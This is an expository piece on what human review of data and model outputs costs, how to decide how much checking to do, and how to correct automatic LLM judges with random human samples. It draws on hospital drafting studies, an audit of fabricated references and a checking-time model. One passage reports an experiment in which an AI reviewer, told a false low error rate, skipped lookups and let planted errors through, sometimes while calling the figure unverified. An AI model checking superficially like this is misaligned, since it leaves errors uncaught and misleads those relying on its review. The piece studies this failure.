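The audits show that users learn little from being told that people checked a dataset. "Human-verified" could describe the work of three engineers who judged each problem independently or of a reviewer who stopped after five minutes. Users can't tell from the label whether the reviewers worked out the answer themselves or only read the explanation, or what they did when they disagreed. With a record of what each reviewer checked and left unchecked, users could answer most of these questions. They also want to know what share of accepted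 items are still wrong, which a blind random audit can estimate with an uncertainty interval.

A dataset of model-written questions could be described in the same words and be less reliable, since a model's mistakes tend to be more systematic than a person's.

### Fabricated references in published papers

Published papers have usually passed a human check too, by editors and peer reviewers. Topaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Lancet*, audited only the reference lists of such papers. They checked 97.1 million references and judged 4,046 of them, in 2,810 papers, to be fabricated, meaning the cited work does not exist. The rate rose from about 4 to 56.9 fabricated references per 10,000 papers.

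Only software can do this at such a scale, because a person spending one minute on each reference would need about 1.6 million hours. The software typically searches bibliographic databases for the reference's title, authors, year and any identifier, then applies a rule for how closely a record must match to count as the same work. If no record matches closely enough, the software flags the reference as suspect.

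A rule that requires an exact title match will flag genuine works with a misprint in the title. Any rule can also flag a genuine work missing from the databases, such as an old book chapter or a government report. A loose rule will pass an invented reference if its title resembles a real one or if it carries a real paper's identifier.

Fabricated references are so rare that false alarms could easily outnumber them. The 4,046 reported are about one in 24,000 of the references checked. If a lookup failed to find one genuine reference in 10,000, it would flag about 9,700 genuine references, more than twice the reported number of fabricated ones. A credible count therefore depends on checking the failed matches carefully and dropping doubtful cases, so it is more likely to be an undercount than a raw list of failed matches would be.

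False alarms could also increase over time, because newer papers cite newer works that a database may not have indexed yet. Even a constant rate of fabrication could then appear to rise. Indexing delays alone seem unlikely to explain a fourteenfold rise.

Language models are the obvious explanation for the rise in references that can't be found, since they are known to invent references and the timing fits. If the earlier rate of about 4 per 10,000 is what people produce without models, roughly 53 of the 56.9 need another explanation. That is fairly good evidence about the rise as a whole but much weaker evidence about any particular paper, because a failed lookup doesn't show who made up the reference. An author could have invented it or copied it from another paper. A provenance record could settle the question for a single paper, but few papers have one.

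The study shows that an error anyone could find with a search can survive peer review. It doesn't show that reviewers are bad at spotting fabricated references, since journals rarely ask them to look up every one. It also can't count the fabricated references that reviewers removed before publication. To catch these errors, reviewers have to be told to run the search, or software has to run it for them.

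Finding the errors led to few corrections. Publishers had responded to only about 45 of the 2,810 affected papers, leaving 98.4% without a response. Until the rest are corrected, other authors can copy their faulty references, and a later lookup will find those references in papers whose authors may never have used a model.

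## What review costs and how much of it to buy

An editor who wants to catch fabricated references has to pay someone to look up every reference, and nearly all of them will be real. In most review, the team similarly pays to check every item but benefits only from finding the few that are wrong. Whether the review is worth its cost depends on how many items are wrong, how long it takes to find an error, and how much harm an undetected error does.

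### The costs for a thousand summaries

The table below uses invented figures for 1,000 trial summaries, 100 of which contain an error. One reviewer checks each summary, catching 60% of those with an error and wrongly flagging 5% of those without one.

| Cost | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Marking | 15 seconds per summary to record what the reviewer checked | 4 |
| Reading | 1 minute per summary | 17 |
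| Looking up sources | 8 claims per summary, 30 seconds each | 67 |
| False alarms | 45 correct summaries flagged, 5 minutes each | 4 |
| Settling disagreements | 20 disputed flags, two people for 15 minutes each | 10 |
| Repair | 60 errors, 10 minutes each | 10 |
| Escaped errors | 40 errors, 10 hours each | 400 |

Review takes about 111 hours, 60% of it spent looking up sources. Without review, all 100 errors would get through and waste 1,000 hours, so review roughly halves the total, to 511 hours. But if each escaped error wastes only one hour, the total is 151 hours with review and 100 without. The decision therefore depends mostly on the time wasted per escaped error (the last row), which is also the hardest figure to estimate because the loss usually falls on someone outside the team.

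Review times vary widely with the material. Unaided crowdworkers labelled the short New York quotes in 54 seconds each, while the scientists who rated reviews of *Nature* papers spent 9.5 minutes on each criticism. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) cites figures from GDPval, OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks, in which an expert took 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a finished one. At a hypothetical wage of $60 an hour, that review costs $109. The people who learned to recognise machine-written articles earned $865 for 300 articles, or just under $3 each.

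Reviewing also limits how much time a model can save. Even if a model did the GDPval tasks instantly and perfectly, an expert who reviewed every result would finish at most 3.7 times faster than by doing the work herself. Lijo calculates that GPT-5 made the work between 1.12 and 3.56 times faster, depending on how much of each rejected draft the expert had to redo. The "roughly 100x faster" figure in OpenAI's announcement counts only the model's time.

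### Drafting replies to patients

Hospitals have tested whether model-written drafts save time once someone has to read and edit them. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed computer logs from 75 health professionals in a large New York City health system between October 2023 and August 2024. The software drafted a reply to every patient message, including the 80% that got no reply. The professionals used 19.4% of the drafts, and better prompts raised the share from 12% to 20%. Drafts shortened turnaround time by 6.76%, although staff needed slightly more steps.

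According to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, the median response took 331 seconds with an AI draft and 355 without one, a saving of 24 seconds, or about 7%, but staff often lost that time by reviewing, editing or ignoring drafts. A rough calculation shows how easily this can happen. Of 100 messages, 20 get a reply, and about four of those replies start from a draft, if the 19.4% rate of draft use counts only messages that got a reply. Those four drafts save about a minute and a half in total, which staff would lose by spending one second on each of the other 96 drafts.

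Even the 24 seconds may not be due to the drafts. The professionals chose which drafts to use, and they may have used them mostly for simple messages they would have answered quickly anyway.

Other hospitals had similar results. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 studies. In one trial with 162 staff, people used 20% of the drafts on average and spent as long reading and writing as before, although they reported less exhaustion. In another, physicians with drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying, and their replies were longer. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found inconsistent time savings across 35 studies, though many clinicians felt that the drafts reduced their workload. A team that wants to know whether drafts save time should therefore measure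 the time spent instead of asking the reviewers.

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto et al., 2026) estimated the editing work without timing anyone. Clinicians wrote replies to patient messages, and the researchers used a trained model to estimate how much of each AI draft the clinician could keep and how much of the clinician's own reply the draft already contained. For the best commercial system, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt listing what good replies contain, the figures were 20% and 43%. To end up with her own reply, a clinician would therefore have to delete four fifths of the draft and write more than half of the reply herself.

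Seegmiller and colleagues combine the two figures into a score of 0.26, which they interpret as a 26% reduction in editing. But when they used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the reduction was only 24%. Clinicians evidently write quite different replies to the same message, so the low scores don't prove that the drafts were bad. A clinician might also accept a good draft that she would have worded differently, and so edit less than the score suggests. But the score leaves out the time she needs to read and check the draft. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports that the researchers plan to measure actual editing time.

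The drafts often left out questions. Without special prompts or training, the models asked about symptoms in 2% of their drafts, while clinicians did so in 36% of their replies. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking medication for acid reflux reported persistent nausea. The draft suggested changing her diet, but her physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A physician who edits only what the draft says could easily overlook a missing question, so she has to think through the patient's message herself, which takes much of the time the draft was meant to save.

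### When checking pays for itself

*Counting the Bandages*, an October 2026 preprint by Lijo, offers a simple model for deciding how long to check a draft. Lijo, an independent researcher, wrote it alone with substantial help from Anthropic's Claude and collected no data on people, but its formulas are still useful for seeing which quantities matter.

Suppose a share *q* of drafts contains an error. If a draft is wrong, the reviewer needs *k* minutes on average to find the error, and she is equally likely to find it in any minute until she does. After *V* minutes, her chance of having found it is

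$$1-e^{-V/k}$$

An error that she finds costs *R* minutes to repair. One that escapes costs *c* minutes later on, so finding it saves *c* − *R* minutes. In the first minute of checking, she has a chance of about *q*/*k* of finding an error, so that minute saves *q*(*c* − *R*)/*k* minutes on average. It is worth spending if this is more than one minute, which is the case when *q* exceeds

$$q^{\dagger}=\frac{k}{c-R}$$

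The longer she checks, the fewer drafts still contain an error that she hasn't found. She should stop when their share has fallen to *q*†, because another minute would then cost more than it saves. The best checking time is therefore

$$V^{*}=k\,\ln\frac{q}{q^{\dagger}}$$

In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find and ten to repair, and an escaped error loses 600 minutes, so *q*† is 5/590, or about 0.85%. The next table applies the formulas to drafters with different error rates.

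| Error rate of the drafts | Best checking time per draft | Catch rate | Errors that escape per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 5 |

In this model, a better drafter saves time but doesn't reduce the number of errors that escape review until its error rate falls below 0.85%. Above that rate, the reviewer checks less each time the drafter improves, and her catch rate falls just enough to offset the improvement. A 15% catch rate would look careless to an auditor, but it is the cheapest choice here. The low-prevalence effect could lower the catch rate further.

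The team can reduce the number of errors that escape by making errors easier to find. If links from claims to sources cut the time to find an error from five minutes to two and a half, *q*† falls to 0.42%, and half as many errors escape. This is a reason to spend four minutes per summary on claim links when several people will check or reuse the text.

The stakes matter as much. If an escaped error takes up one hour of work instead of ten, *q*† rises to 10%. So a team could reasonably check a model's text when it will become a reference label, but accept the same text unchecked when a wrong grade would only slightly change an average.

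Before it stops checking, the team needs evidence that the error rate is below *q*†. By a slightly more exact version of the rule of three (3/*n*), this takes 352 audited drafts with no errors. Catching 95% of the errors takes 15 minutes per draft in Lijo's model, so the audit would take 88 hours. Even a drafter with a true error rate of 0.5%, low enough to skip checking, would produce 352 clean drafts in a row only 17% of the time.

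### What the model leaves out

Lijo assumes that each draft has at most one error that matters, that repairs are always correct and that the reviewer never raises a false alarm. She also has to know the drafts' error rate and value other people's time as much as her own. Employers who pay by the item give her a reason to value her own time more.

The model assumes that a reviewer who keeps looking will eventually find any error, which seems to be its weakest assumption for machine-written text. A reviewer who doesn't know that a dose is dangerous, or doesn't have the document that contradicts the draft, can read for an hour without finding the error. More checking time is wasted on such errors, and the team would do better to pay for an expert or get the missing source.

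Errors may also take longer to find as models improve, because the obvious mistakes disappear first. If a new model makes half as many errors but each takes ten minutes to find instead of five, *q*† doubles to 1.7%. If the new error rate is above 1.7%, twice as many errors remain after review as before, even though the drafts are better.

Lijo tested changes to the assumptions and found that the logarithmic formula for checking time fails when the chance of finding an error rises or falls during the search. If the reviewer stops at the first error instead of checking for a fixed time, the share of drafts with an escaped error rises slightly as the drafter gets better, from 0.60% at an error rate of 30% to 0.84% at 2%.

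The prediction that overconfidence makes reviewers faster and less accurate held in all 12 comparisons with different search patterns, counting one tie. In the basic model, a reviewer who thinks the drafts are ten times more accurate than they are saves about 12 minutes per draft, but the whole operation loses 33.5 minutes once someone has dealt with the extra errors. A reviewer who makes the opposite mistake wastes only seven minutes. A team that is unsure of the error rate should therefore assume a high one.

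### An AI reviewer with a false error rate

Lijo tested this prediction on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. The model checked short briefs, each with nine financial figures about three companies, and could look them up in the companies' official filings. According to the prompt, each lookup took three minutes and each missed error wasted ten hours. Checking all nine figures therefore saves time on average when more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error.

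The test used 40 briefs, 12 of which (30%) contained a planted error. When the prompt gave the true error rate, the reviewer let no errors through. When the prompt gave a rate of 3%, the reviewer made 7.2 fewer lookups on average and missed the errors in nine briefs. This left errors in 22.5% of all the briefs (the interval for the increase is 10 to 35 points). The false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes in escaped errors.

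The reviewer corrected a wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed the error, so it missed errors only because it didn't look. Another version of the prompt told it to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the 3% figure unverified but then checked nothing, much like the people who doubted a model's answer and accepted it anyway.

The experiment supports the claim about overconfidence but not the formula for checking time. In another test with true error rates from 2% upwards, 96% of reviews looked up either all nine figures or none, rather than checking gradually more as the rate rose. Looking up all nine also caught every planted error. The prompt stated the costs, so the reviewer could do the arithmetic. People rarely know these costs, and the experiment doesn't directly show how they would behave.

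Lijo also describes a case where review was unnecessary. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, wrote 140 briefs with no errors except the planted ones. This puts its error rate below about 2.1%, under the 4.5% at which checking becomes worthwhile. Drafting with Haiku and reviewing with Sonnet cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone, and took 3.2 times as long.

### Choosing which items to check

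A team that can't afford to check everything has to choose which items to check. A random sample gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate but finds few errors, as with the audits of test sets.

Risk-based selection finds more problems by concentrating on items that are more likely to be wrong or would do more harm if they were. The model's own confidence is one indication of risk. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate their confidence on two multiple-choice tests and found that confident answers were generally more accurate. But the confidence figures were unreliable, and one model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 59.6 percentage points. A team can use confidence to rank items, but it shouldn't assume that 95% confidence means a 5% error rate. It should also check some confident answers, because they may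 include fluent errors.

A team can look for risky items and still estimate the overall error rate if it samples from every confidence level. It divides the items into bands by confidence, checks a random sample from each band and weights each result by the band's size. Choi and colleagues simulated this thousands of times with GPT-5.5's answers, 80.54% of which were correct. With 200 checks, the estimate's typical error was 2.46 percentage points when larger bands got more checks and 4.56 points when all bands got the same number. A simple random sample of 200 would typically be off by about 2.8 points. Bands therefore make the estimate a little more accurate if the team allocates checks in proportion to band size, but less accurate if it uses too many checks on bands with hardly any items.

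Disagreement-based selection sends an item to a person when two sources don't match. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Portuguese programme used it for about 80,000 claims for energy-saving home improvements. Reviewers had a checklist of over 80 items for each claim, and applicants had uploaded 11 documents on average. GPT-4o compared the documents with the form. If an invoice was for €1,254 and the applicant had entered €1,323, a reviewer checked the amount. If the buyer's name matched, the system marked the field "No Verification Needed".

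In a test with 200 samples, reviewers could skip about 76% of the field checks, but their productivity rose by only 20.1%. The matching fields were probably the quickest to check, and reviewers also had other work that the system didn't shorten. The share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8% to 20.4%, which suggests quality didn't suffer, although other things may have changed at the same time. Some reviewers lost confidence in the system after seeing false alerts.

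The remaining danger is a wrong match, for example because the model misread an invoice in the applicant's favour. Marques and colleagues found that such cases were rare in their test, but nobody will notice if they become more common unless reviewers also check a random sample of matching fields.

### Correcting an automatic judge

Many teams have a language model grade every answer and ask people to check a sample. Prediction-powered inference combines the two. Suppose an automatic judge passes 82% of 10,000 answers. People check 400 of the answers, chosen at random, and pass 76% of them. The judge passed 83% of the same 400, so it was seven points too generous. Subtracting those seven points from its overall result gives the corrected estimate:

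$$82\%-(83\%-76\%)=75\%$$

One can also start from the 76% that people passed. The judge passed 83% of the 400 answers and 82% of the whole set, which suggests that the sample was a little better than average, so the estimate drops one point to 75%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, as long as the checked answers are a random sample. A poor judge only makes it less precise. Suppose the judge was more generous than the human reviewers on 36 of the 400 checked answers and stricter on eight. The corrected estimate is then 75%, give or take 3.3 points. With the human checks alone, the estimate would be 76%, give or take 4.2 points, and the team would need about 660 checks to match the precision of the corrected estimate.

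If they disagreed on 80 answers, 54 in one direction and 26 in the other, the correction would still be seven points, but the uncertainty would grow to 4.4 points. The team would have done better to ignore the judge. A variant called PPI++ avoids most of this loss by giving a poor judge less weight. If the judge had half weight, for instance, the human result would move by half a point, to 75.5%.

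Based on simulations, Arawjo (2026) recommends in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that the squared correlation between a judge's scores and people's be at least 0.4, and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. The squared correlation would be 0.46 for the judge with 44 disagreements and 0.16 for the one with 80. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels to calculate anything.

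The correction is still needed when a judge is reported to agree well with people. Arawjo found that when researchers run significance tests directly on a judge's numerical scores, the risk of a false finding can be highest at "almost perfect" agreement. One likely reason is that a consistent judge's scores have little random noise, so even a small bias looks significant. For example, if the judge scores long answers slightly higher, its scores may show a clear difference between two equally good models when one writes more.

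AI judges may save less human work than their accuracy suggests. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers and calculated how many human labels each pairing would need to match a direct human audit. Only 6 of 56 pairings needed fewer labels than the audit on one test, and none did on the other. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly but would have needed four times as many human labels as the audit. Most answers were right, so a judge could score well by accepting nearly all of them. Many judges accepted too many wrong answers.

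That count is probably too pessimistic for prediction-powered inference. Choi and colleagues corrected for the judges' errors using their catch and false-alarm rates, as in the formula for estimating what share of texts a model wrote. Chen and colleagues show that this correction is less precise than prediction-powered inference in large samples.

As results come in, a team can also choose which items people check. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) proposes a method that lets the team look at the uncertainty after every label and stop once it is small enough. In simulations, its intervals stayed valid even when all the LLM judges failed together on about 8% of the items. As with the simpler correction, the result is valid because the human checks are chosen at random, and good judges only reduce the number of checks needed.

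### When the human checks are wrong

All of these corrections assume that the human verdicts are correct. If people pass wrong answers, the corrected estimate includes their mistakes, and the interval around it doesn't account for them.

If the people who checked the 400 answers caught only 80% of the wrong ones and raised no false alarms, the corrected estimate of 25% wrong answers would be too low. The true share would be 25% divided by 0.8, or about 31%. The model's real score would then be 69% instead of 75%, well outside the interval of 3.3 points. Checking another 10,000 answers in the same way would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure. If the reviewers also marked 5% of the correct answers as wrong, the real score would be about 73%, because these false alarms would partly offset the missed errors.

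Showing people the judge's verdicts first would make the problem worse. If they agreed with the judge on half the answers where they would otherwise have disagreed, the correction would shrink from 7 points to 3.5, and the estimate would rise to 78.5%. The judge would seem more accurate, and the team might conclude that it needs fewer human checks.

Choi and colleagues extend their method to imperfect human verification, but any such adjustment requires an estimate of how often the reviewers are wrong. A team can get one by having experts recheck a random part of the sample without seeing the reviewers' verdicts. If reviewers passed 77% of 100 such answers and the experts passed 71%, the reviewers were six points too generous, and the estimate of 75% should fall to 69%. With 100 expert checks, that second correction is uncertain by several points.

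If the budget allows either 400 hurried checks or 200 careful ones, the careful ones are usually better. They might give an estimate centered on the correct figure, with an uncertainty of about six points, while the hurried ones would give an estimate centered six points too high, with an uncertainty of about three points.
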